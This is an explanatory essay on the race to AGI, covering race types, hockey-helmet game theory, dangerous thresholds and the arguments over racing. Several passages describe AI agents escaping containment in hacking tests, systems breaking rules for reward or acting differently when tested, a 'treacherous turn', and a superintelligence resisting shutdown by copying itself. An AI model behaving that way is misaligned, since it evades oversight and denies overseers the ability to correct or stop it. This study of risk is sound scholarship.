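# The race to artificial general intelligence as of 2019, and whether it leads to a dangerous threshold

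## What AGI, a race and a dangerous threshold mean

The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the competition, real or supposed, among companies and governments to be the first to build AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. By 2019 researchers, company leaders and politicians were saying the race was under way, and some warned that it could end in catastrophe. OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT, wrote in its April 2018 Charter that it feared the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race" that left too little time for safety. Late in 2019 Andrew Yang, then a US presidential candidate, said in a debate that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". Pascal and Hwang (2019) quoted the remark in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* and disagreed with it.

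OpenAI was worried about the final stage before AGI is invented, while Yang was worried about a country's standing in data and research spending, which has no final stage. In much of the later quarrel over the race, people are also talking about different things, because they use "AGI", "race" and "threshold" each in several senses.

### AGI, narrow AI and superintelligence

Most AI before 2019 was narrow, meaning engineers built it for one kind of task. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, give the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov and could do almost nothing else. Their survey, written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, defines AGI as AI "that can reason across a wide range of domains". OpenAI's Charter has a more demanding definition: "highly autonomous systems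 that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The institute counts an AI as AGI if its abilities are broad enough. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that an AI can be general without being very sophisticated, and they use a separate term, human-level AI, for systems with intelligence comparable to a person's. Under the Charter, an AGI must be broad, outperform people and work largely on its own. Taken literally, the Charter's phrase "economically valuable work" also includes plumbing and nursing. METR's *AGI*, an overview of definitions from a research group that tests AI systems, excludes physical work and instead requires expert performance on the vast majority of other work, including projects that last months.

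A chatbot that can discuss nearly anything, but that no employer would trust with a job, is therefore arguably AGI by the institute's definition but clearly not by OpenAI's. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to resolve this disagreement by grading AGI in five levels. According to METR, the researchers put systems such as ChatGPT on the lowest level, "Emerging AGI", because they were broad but did worse than a typical skilled adult at most things.

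The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. People who describe "reaching AGI" as the end of a race therefore need to specify which event they mean.

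Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term familiar with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The statistician I. J. Good had written of "ultraintelligent" machines in 1965, and according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), writers often use all three terms as if they meant the same thing. The difference matters for the race because many of the gravest warnings concern superintelligence, while most of the companies' stated plans in 2019 concerned AGI. The two are linked by a conjecture that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence; *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says only that superintelligence "may soon follow". Companies have since begun to use the word "superintelligence" themselves. OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's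 principles in April 2026 in Altman (2026), *Our principles*. He kept AGI as the mission, did not define it, and warned of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence.

### Races with a finish line and races without one

Economists call it a technological race when the first developer of something takes the largest reward. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the idea to AI companies while all three were at OpenAI. They noticed that most writing on the subject assumed a race that ends when someone reaches a goal, such as the Moon or a patent. AGI would end the race in this way only if its first owner could stay ahead permanently, for instance because progress had become so sudden or so fast that nobody could catch up. Askell and colleagues called the case for this "speculative".

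The alternative Askell and colleagues describe is a perpetual race, in which firms compete to stay ahead and no achievement ends the competition. Most commercial research is like this. Companies still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small, but a firm that falls behind this year can lead the next. It may even gain by being late, since it can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Citing the economic literature, they add that one firm tends to come to dominate a perpetual race, and that a leader far in front has less reason to give up safety for speed.

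A military arms race is different, and scholars of war define it fairly strictly. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 work. Two or more states of roughly comparable strength must be raising their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent and sometimes as high as 25. The Anglo-German naval rivalry before 1914 is a standard case. Scharre found no such race in AI. One estimate put US defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Private spending was much larger, but he argued that it did not count towards an arms race because most of it had nothing to do with weapons. The figures are old, but the test is still useful for distinguishing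 an arms race from hard competition over a technology.

Winning ends the contest only in the race to an end point, and this changes how much risk a sensible competitor will take. Suppose a developer can skip a month of safety tests. Skipping them is worthwhile if the added chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, exceeds the added chance of an accident, multiplied by the harm it would cause. In a perpetual race, winning is worth some months of extra sales. If the winner keeps the prize for ever and the loser can never recover, winning is worth so much that even a small gain in speed can seem to justify a large risk.

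People still disagree about which kind of race this is. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon, and that knowledge leaks to rivals too fast for any lead to last. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, maintains that the contest is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Talk of a race could also do harm whether or not the race exists, so Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assessed the dangers of such talk separately from those of an actual race.

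### The race to the bottom

The fear that competitors will cut corners rests on an old argument, and the classic illustration is ice hockey. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Schelling (1973) began with a *Newsweek* report published after a player suffered a terrible head injury. Players knew that helmets would protect them, but most did not wear them. One player explained that he went without "because the other guys don't", and added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear a helmet.

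EconPort, a teaching site for economics, describes this as a game between two teams. Players without helmets see and hear slightly better, overheat less and look more frightening. Each team's first choice is therefore to play bareheaded against a team in helmets, and its last choice is to wear helmets against a bareheaded team. Of the other two outcomes, both teams prefer everybody wearing helmets to nobody wearing them, because the odds of winning are the same and there are fewer injuries. But each team does better without helmets whatever the other team does, so nobody wears one and both teams get the outcome they rank third out of four.

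That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The concept is named after the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium can be good or bad for the players. Drivers who all keep to the right are in a good one. The hockey teams were in a bad one, and a rule got them out of it. Starting with the 1979–80 season, the National Hockey League required every new player to wear a helmet, and the last player without one retired after the 1996–97 season.

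In a race to the bottom, competitors gradually cut precautions, each because the others do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this process among teams building AI. One team reduces its safety measures slightly to gain speed, the others respond by reducing theirs, and this continues until no team can gain by cutting further. Askell and colleagues suggest that competition could push safety so low that even the winner would barely benefit from winning.

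They also ask why drug companies, which are also in a hurry, do not do the same. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers penalize those companies for their failures, which raises the minimum safety standard to a level most people accept. Such pressures were weak in AI in 2019. The comparison with hockey also understates the problem with AI, because a player without a helmet risks mainly his own head, while an AI accident could hurt people who never bought the product and had no say in how carefully it was made.

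### Three thresholds

The claim that there is a dangerous threshold sets the AGI debate apart from concerns about cutting corners in other industries. Such a threshold is a level of capability beyond which people could no longer correct a serious mistake or overcome a rival's lead. Writers have meant at least three different things by it.

One is AI that its makers cannot control. METR describes loss of control as AI operating beyond human oversight, either because people have given up that oversight or because the system actively undermines it. The difficulty of making a very capable AI do what its designers intend is called the control problem, or the alignment problem. Designers can only give a system a target that stands in for what they want, and the system may meet the target without doing what they want. For example, an AI told to reduce a hospital's recorded waiting times may do so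 by delaying when patients are recorded. People can notice and fix such a target in a weak system, but the worry is that a more capable one could prevent the fix. Engineers can try to contain such a system, but if it is much cleverer than they are, it may escape in a way they did not foresee, and safety would then depend on whether they got its aims right. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has since listed loss of control among four systemic risks that companies must assess and reduce, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

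Other writers mean AI that obeys its owner and gives that owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Bostrom, who coined the phrase, meant a lead that would allow "complete world domination". Askell and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose tools for cyber attack and defence are more than a decade ahead of everyone else's, and they note that a lead could be alarming well before it was decisive in Bostrom's sense.

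The remaining meaning is AI that can improve itself. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in capability as each generation built the next. Fitzgerald and colleagues observe that the first machine, often called a seed AI, would not have to be AGI. It would only have to be good at AI research.

A system could cross any one of these lines without the others. The company with the cyber tools may be able to shut down any competitor on earth, even though its system follows orders and has no skill at building AI. An AI running a regional power grid might pursue the wrong target, and its engineers might be unable to stop it without a ruinous blackout. They would have lost control, though nobody would have gained dominance and the system would never have altered its own design. A third system might make real improvements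 to itself, each smaller than the last, while remaining obedient and no better than its rivals. In 2026 there was a mild example of control failing without the others. Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, published by the Center for a New American Security, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during tests of their hacking skills. Those escapes made no company dominant, and they fell far short of an irreversible loss of control.

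In the best-known catastrophe story, an AI improves itself into a superintelligence, escapes control and takes over. Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise a model by Barrett and Baum that breaks this story into six conditions, all of which must hold: superintelligence is possible, somebody creates the seed AI, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI doesn't arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting. The overall risk is the product of the six probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If each were an illustrative 80 percent, the overall risk would be about 26 percent. A person can therefore find every condition likely but still think the whole story improbable, or dismiss the story because they strongly doubt one condition.

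Whether hurrying looks wise also depends on which threshold a person fears. An AI that nobody can control would be dangerous almost regardless of who built it, so every competitor has reason to want the others to slow down. But slowing down is the risky course if the danger is a rival's decisive advantage. Self-improvement matters to both arguments because it might make a lead of a few months permanent, giving the race a finish line it otherwise seems to lack. Even Arbel and Tokson allow self-improvement as a possible exception, though they doubt that the gains would compound fast enough.

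These differences have led to four views of the race. Some people think it leads to catastrophe, because rivals will keep cutting precautions until one of them builds something no one can control. Others think the race must be won, because somebody will build AGI anyway and the worst result is for the wrong company or state to build it first. A third group denies that there is a race, or holds that calling the competition a race makes people behave as if it were one. The rest accept that the competition is real and often reckless, but expect AI's powers to grow and spread gradually, with no single decisive threshold.

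## The view that the race leads to catastrophe

People who believe that the race leads to catastrophe argue that the first developer of AGI would win an enormous prize. Because precautions take time, each developer will cut them for fear of coming second. They also think that past some level of capability, nobody could switch off or repair a system that had gone wrong. They conclude that the race makes a disaster more likely for everyone, including the winner. This view doesn't require believing that the developers are villains or that machines will hate people.

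Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had already combined these claims in a paper outline that compared a race to an intelligence explosion with the race to build the atomic bomb. Two years later, they and Bostrom formally modeled the trade-off between safety and speed.

### Why careful people would cut precautions

Shulman and Armstrong expected the prize to be a faster rate of invention rather than a better weapon. A country that lags slightly in military drones can still deter an attack with nuclear missiles. But they imagined a government that has advanced AI to itself for a few months or years and uses it to start an intelligence explosion. Rivals who were months behind would then be many generations of technology behind. If AI made research a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would be worth fifty years of progress at the old pace. Leads of a few months or years have been common. The first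 five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union came second so soon partly because it had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme.

Their example of a precaution that slows a developer down is supervision. A developer with more computing power can run an AI that thinks faster than people do, or run many copies of it. Either would speed up research but make it impossible for people to check the work in detail. A team that insisted on checking would have to limit its system to human speed while a rival's ran at full speed.

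Teams are tempted to skip safety checks because the winner keeps most of the gains, while an accident threatens everyone. Suppose two teams are level, the prize is worth 100 to the winner, and each team would lose 100 in a disaster. One team can skip a safety test, which raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points and the chance of disaster by five. Skipping the test adds 10 to its expected winnings and 5 to its expected losses, so it skips, and the other team does the same. Now the teams are level again, the chance of disaster is ten points higher, and each team is 10 worse off on average than if both had run the test. The numbers are invented, but the hockey players faced the same problem.

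Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic or most cavalier competitors to take the lead, so it would not help much if most teams were cautious. They also thought the atomic bomb offered little guidance on whether leaders would accept a serious risk of extinction. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations indicated that this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to decide whether to accept such a risk to get the bomb.

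### How a small lead could become total

The argument so far applies to any dangerous product, but most accidents leave survivors who can change the design. The idea that an accident with AI might not leave that chance goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

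That proviso is an early statement of the control problem, but Good wanted to hurry, writing that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. He thought somebody would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century. His reasoning also leaves open how large each improvement would be, and an explosion requires improvements that stay about the same size or grow. If each were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first, and people might keep pace.

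Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took an example of such growth from nuclear physics. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago finished a pile of uranium and graphite, built in layers. The reaction in the pile depended on k, roughly the number of new neutrons each neutron led to. The reaction died away if k was below 1 and kept growing if k was above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57.

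Yudkowsky suggested that self-improving AI might have its own k, which would be the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. If k is 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,670 in all, and then the process stops. If k is 1.0006, the process continues until something else runs out. Engineers who added effort as steadily as Fermi's crew added layers might notice little until one more small step raised k above 1.

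Progress would then happen at the machine's speed. Yudkowsky described a mind a million times faster than a human one, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He guessed that it might need about a week to get from solving protein folding to building its own molecular machinery, so a competitor one month behind would have no time to respond. He called this a first-mover effect, because the future would depend on the makeup of whichever mind crossed the threshold first. That mind could kill people without malice, by using the matter they depend on for something else.

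Testing might not reveal the fault in time. In 2001 the researcher Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and gestures, and treat it as their reward. Yudkowsky replied that a weak AI of this kind could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a very powerful one might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. By then, he argued, its makers could no longer alter it against its will. Hibbard disputed the comparison behind this example and pointed out that he had since replaced the proposal. Yudkowsky thought the jump in ability was likely but declined to give narrow odds, and he assumed a large jump partly out of prudence.

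Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the outcome depend on how fast the rise would be. He wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of improving the system

Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as "optimization power", the effort put into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. While people supply the effort, it grows slowly. Once the system supplies most of it, effort rises with the system's intelligence, and improvement speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as fast. If the climb to superintelligence took decades, followers could catch up by copying, hiring or stealing. If it took days, one project would probably finish before the next had begun, because competitors are seldom only days apart. At speeds in between, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible. He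 added that he was not predicting an imminent breakthrough.

### The warnings of 2019

In April 2019 the argument reached the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans. Torres (2019), in *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence*, warned that if nobody had solved the control problem before the first AGI arrived, the default outcome "could be total human annihilation". Torres called an arms race "profoundly foolish" because it would "almost certainly" compromise safety precautions, and might therefore be fatal to the whole species as well as to the participating states. The prediction about precautions is the more confident of the two, and later evidence of how people behave in a race can test it.

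Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had given a milder warning, which did not mention extinction or a point of no return. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a June 2019 meeting in San Francisco about cooperation, Duettmann, Karp and colleagues quote him as wanting to avoid a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening and safety gets cut". He considered this a big coordination problem "on a global scale". His warning matters because DeepMind was itself trying to build AGI, so he knew the temptation first-hand. But he was describing something he feared, and his remark is not evidence that anyone had yet cut corners.

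### The case in 2026

In October 2026, Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung restated the case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a country that races could lose, provoke a war, or help bring about a superintelligence that nobody controls.

The main addition to the older argument is war, which could cause a catastrophe even if AI stayed under human control. A race would push armed forces to automate, perhaps even the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to measure than a missile stockpile, so two rival governments could each believe they were stronger. A government that saw its rival nearing a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over research that looked harmless,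 but they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

They are also less sure that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead. The race is still dangerous if the racers merely believe in that advantage, because a government that wrongly feared a first strike might be quick to attack.

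Expectations about speed have changed too. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's forecast, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the world would have no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". They allow that progress could be faster still, but a tenfold speed-up is much slower than one machine remaking the world in a week. At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not come to dominate the Soviet Union, so a lead of that size could be frightening without being decisive.

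The claim about lost control now concerns systems that engineers train. Training rewards a system for doing what the trainer wants, but many different aims could produce the same behaviour, and the trainer mostly cannot tell which aim the system has. In 2011 this kind of worry was almost entirely theoretical. Rendall and colleagues can now cite systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and others that often recognise when they are being tested and sometimes act differently as a result. The theory predicted this behaviour, but these systems are still far too weak to make the harm irreversible.

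Proponents of this view argue that switching off a superintelligence would not be a reliable remedy. It would have a strong reason to prevent this, since it could achieve almost none of its aims once switched off, and it might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They offer less support for how likely any of this is. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but an AI can seek power and fail to get it. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

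Rendall and colleagues think a race would not only lead to skipped tests but also draw money and researchers away from safety work, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for Americans and Chinese to study the problem together. But they think the incentives are better than in the hockey game in one respect. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a state that learned how to align one would gain by sharing the method. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

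### Which claims evidence can test

Parts of the argument are conceptual and follow from the meaning of its terms, while the rest is empirical and depends on how companies, governments and machines behave.

| Claim | Conceptual part | Empirical part |
|---|---|---|
| The first AGI brings an enormous prize | If progress speeds up enough, a short lead becomes a large one | How much AI speeds up AI research, and how soon rivals catch up |
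| Precautions cost time | Very little, since some precautions may also improve the product | How long safety work delays a release |
| Each racer cuts precautions | This follows if speed is worth more to a racer than its own share of the risk | Whether developers under pressure do cut tests, staff or safeguards |
| Nobody can recall a system past some point | Almost any lasting aim gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown | Whether trained systems have lasting aims, and whether they can defeat their overseers |
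| The race makes disaster more likely for all | This follows if the other four claims hold | Nothing beyond the other four |

The speed of self-improvement is the most measurable part of the threshold claim. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later treated it as a matter of returns, or how much more ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself. He called this an open problem. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online companion to the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025, puts the margin between useful power and an explosion in Fermi's reactor at little more than half a percent. Fermi's team had worked out the rules beforehand and knew where to stop. Nobody can yet calculate the corresponding margin for AI, so researchers have to measure whether the gains from each round of improvement are growing or shrinking.

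Loss of control is harder to test in advance. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that a system could appear benevolent while it was weak and do great harm once it was strong, which Bostrom later called a "treacherous turn". If they are right, optimists and pessimists would both expect a weak system to behave well, so good behaviour is little evidence for either view. Bad behaviour is more informative, as is any difference between how a system behaves when it has signs that people are watching and how it behaves when it has none.

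The argument concludes that a race makes catastrophe more likely than it would otherwise be, which can be true even if catastrophe is unlikely. Someone could accept every step and put the chance at 1 percent without a race and 2 percent with one. That person might still want to race if a rival's victory seemed worse than the extra risk.

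## The view that the race must be won by the right side

Many people who want their own side to win the race accept much of the warning about catastrophe. They think somebody will build AGI whatever a careful developer or a democratic government does, so staying out would only leave the decisions to worse people.

Suppose a reckless developer will build AGI unless someone else does first, and its AGI would have a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A careful developer, whose AGI would have a 10 percent chance, enters the race and is as likely to win as to lose. The overall risk falls to 20 percent. But the careful developer has to hurry, and its entry gives the reckless one a reason to hurry too. If haste adds ten percentage points to each developer's risk, the overall risk returns to 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but the argument for entering depends on how much safer the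 careful developer is and how much its entry speeds everyone up.

Supporters add that a large lead is itself a safety measure, because a developer two years ahead, unlike one only two weeks ahead, can stop for a year to test and repair its system and still finish first.

Companies make this argument about their competitors, and governments make it about rival states. To support it, a company has to show that it is more careful than other companies, and a government has to show that a rival's victory would be worse than the dangers of racing.

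### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI feared a late-stage race, so it promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This is plausible, since a laboratory with no advanced systems cannot study them firsthand, and rivals have little reason to copy its practices.

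But a company at the cutting edge pushes its rivals to catch up, which intensifies the race it fears. The promise offers a way out only if another project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, which is less likely the harder OpenAI works to stay ahead. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether the other project was safety-conscious and likely to succeed, at the point when it would have the most to give up by saying yes. If the leader seemed careless, the promise would not apply, and OpenAI would, by its own reasoning, have grounds to race harder.

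Money adds to the tension. In May 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Investors who have paid for a lead would probably object if the company gave it away. OpenAI once had an answer to this. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome.

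There is no public record of OpenAI acting on the promise. One critic, whose essay is summarised in Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, wanted the company to step aside for its competitor Anthropic. OpenAI has not necessarily broken its word, because nobody has established that the promise's conditions were met. But the company's new principles of April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could mean a joint pause, but he named no trigger and did not offer to give up OpenAI's place in the race.

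Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes a different case for competing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes trying to start a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and others have to compete with it on safety. An earlier essay of his, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives the example of Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons. For some models, these filters make up close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users. Some competitors have added their own filters but others have not, and Amodei worries that companies will remove such filters to save money.

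The example shows that a leading company can take a precaution and that some rivals will copy it, but not that the precaution will survive fiercer competition. Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 OpenAI paper on perpetual races, notes in a 2025 essay that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reserve the right to relax their safeguards if others do. He also observes that AI companies often see themselves as safer or more transparent than their rivals. They can't all be right, but each can use the belief to justify going faster.

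### Why democracies should get there first

The fullest statement of the national case by a company leader is also in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Dictators today need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and there are limits to what those people will do. A government with such an AI would not need them. It could also use the AI to overpower other countries.

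Amodei doesn't trust nuclear weapons to prevent this. A powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Defending against these attacks would require a similarly powerful AI, and self-improvement might make the leader impossible to catch. Even if several powers kept pace, each might be able to repress its own people indefinitely.

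He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China has the second most capable AI industry, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. His list of dangerous actors also includes democratic governments and AI companies, so he doesn't claim that power would be safe with whoever wins. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI but to ban its use for mass surveillance and propaganda at home.

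Amodei also does not think that democracies could simply decline to build the technology. In January 2026 he wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He proposed denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which would give democracies a buffer of a few years that they could use to build AI more carefully. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reports that Amodei and RAND call the broader strategy the "entente", while others privately call it "crush China". Tegmark thinks the strategy would harm American security.

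Altman has also said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI before authoritarian states do, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). The argument can also serve AI companies' commercial interests. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told the White House that America's lead was narrowing and urged it to cut regulation. Anthropic would gain if chip controls held back its Chinese competitors. These interests do not make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check its factual claims against independent sources.

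American officials have made similar appeals, though not always about AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, warning that China would win "if we hobble ourselves with unnecessary regulations". Vice President J.D. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

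Yet Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI plan, told TIME that most administration officials thought an intelligence explosion unlikely. They wanted to win a perpetual race, so they have less reason than Amodei to take an extreme risk to win, but they also see less danger in racing.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, took the possibility of catastrophe seriously and still wanted to win. He saw no contradiction between safety and "vigorous efforts to win the race", because the point of winning was to have AI that works for people. That aim is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do when a safety test would mean losing the lead.

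Another argument for speed does not depend on who wins. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes it in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under similar uncertainty between 1945 and 1962. A quick and visible advance would shorten the dangerous period, and AGI could then help leaders predict how rivals would react to their moves. But Kreps assumes that governments could observe one another's progress, and racers have good reason to hide it. Brundage replies in the same collection that the Cold War became more stable only after long work on strategy and diplomacy, whereas AI could change the balance within weeks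 or months.

### The reply in *Against racing to AGI*

In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later helped write the 2026 restatement of the catastrophe view, argued that racing is not even in the winner's interest. They began by granting their opponents' assumptions that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that rivals are racing or soon will be.

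Their first objection is that solving the control problem would remove only one of several dangers. An obedient AGI could still help a small group seize power, and a rival might go to war to prevent that. Rapid change could bring down one institution after another, or people could gradually hand over decisions to machines because their competitors were doing so. Any of these could happen long after the first AGI is built. Amodei shares many of these concerns, but he argues that an authoritarian victory would make the seizure of power far more likely, so a democracy has to weigh that danger against the dangers of haste.

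Many of the remedies are political, and better AI cannot speed them up much. Legislatures need time to debate, and China and the United States would need time to negotiate. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to judge what companies are doing. Defenders of racing can reply that a lead would provide this time, but it would do so only if the leader then slowed down.

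The two sides also disagree about what safety researchers need. Defenders of racing say researchers need advanced systems to study and to use as assistants, and OpenAI has written that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that researchers also need time with each system. If development goes twice as fast, each generation is current for half as long, so researchers learn less before the next one arrives. They add that much safety research consists of tests for danger, which are of little use to a developer that will not stop when its system fails. Both points can be true, and together they favour building a capable system and then staying at that level for a while, which is hard to do in a race.

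Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the winner would dominate. On a hypothetical scale of AI capability, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To stay 15 levels ahead, it would have to prevent theft, and they rate AI companies' security at only two or three on a five-level scale, where five would stop the best-resourced state hackers. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb its data centres. An intelligence explosion might open a large gap but would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result. Amodei concedes that nuclear deterrence may hold but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

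They express the whole argument as a game between two countries, and change the payoffs as each objection comes in. Higher numbers are better.

| What the countries do | The case for racing | With the added risks | With doubts about domination | With the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each | 5 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
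| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

In the case for racing, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, just as each hockey team did better without helmets. Including the gains from cooperation makes the race a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends mostly on the gains from cooperation. Without them, even after allowing for the doubts about domination, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing instead of 0. The argument therefore requires safety agreements to be both valuable and achievable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the superpowers cooperated during the Cold War, and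 they want inspections and penalties so that nobody has to rely on goodwill. They also consider threats to sabotage any project that goes too far, but are unsure whether such threats would prevent a war or start one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, but their sizes also matter to a government that is unsure of its rival. With the final set of numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than one in three. If being the only one not to race is worth −10 instead of 0, as someone who fears a worldwide dictatorship will assume, the order stays the same but the chance has to be above about 85 percent. Someone who expects a race to end in extinction will instead rank the outcome where both race as the worst, and should then hold back even if the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum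 mention that possibility but leave it out of their numbers.

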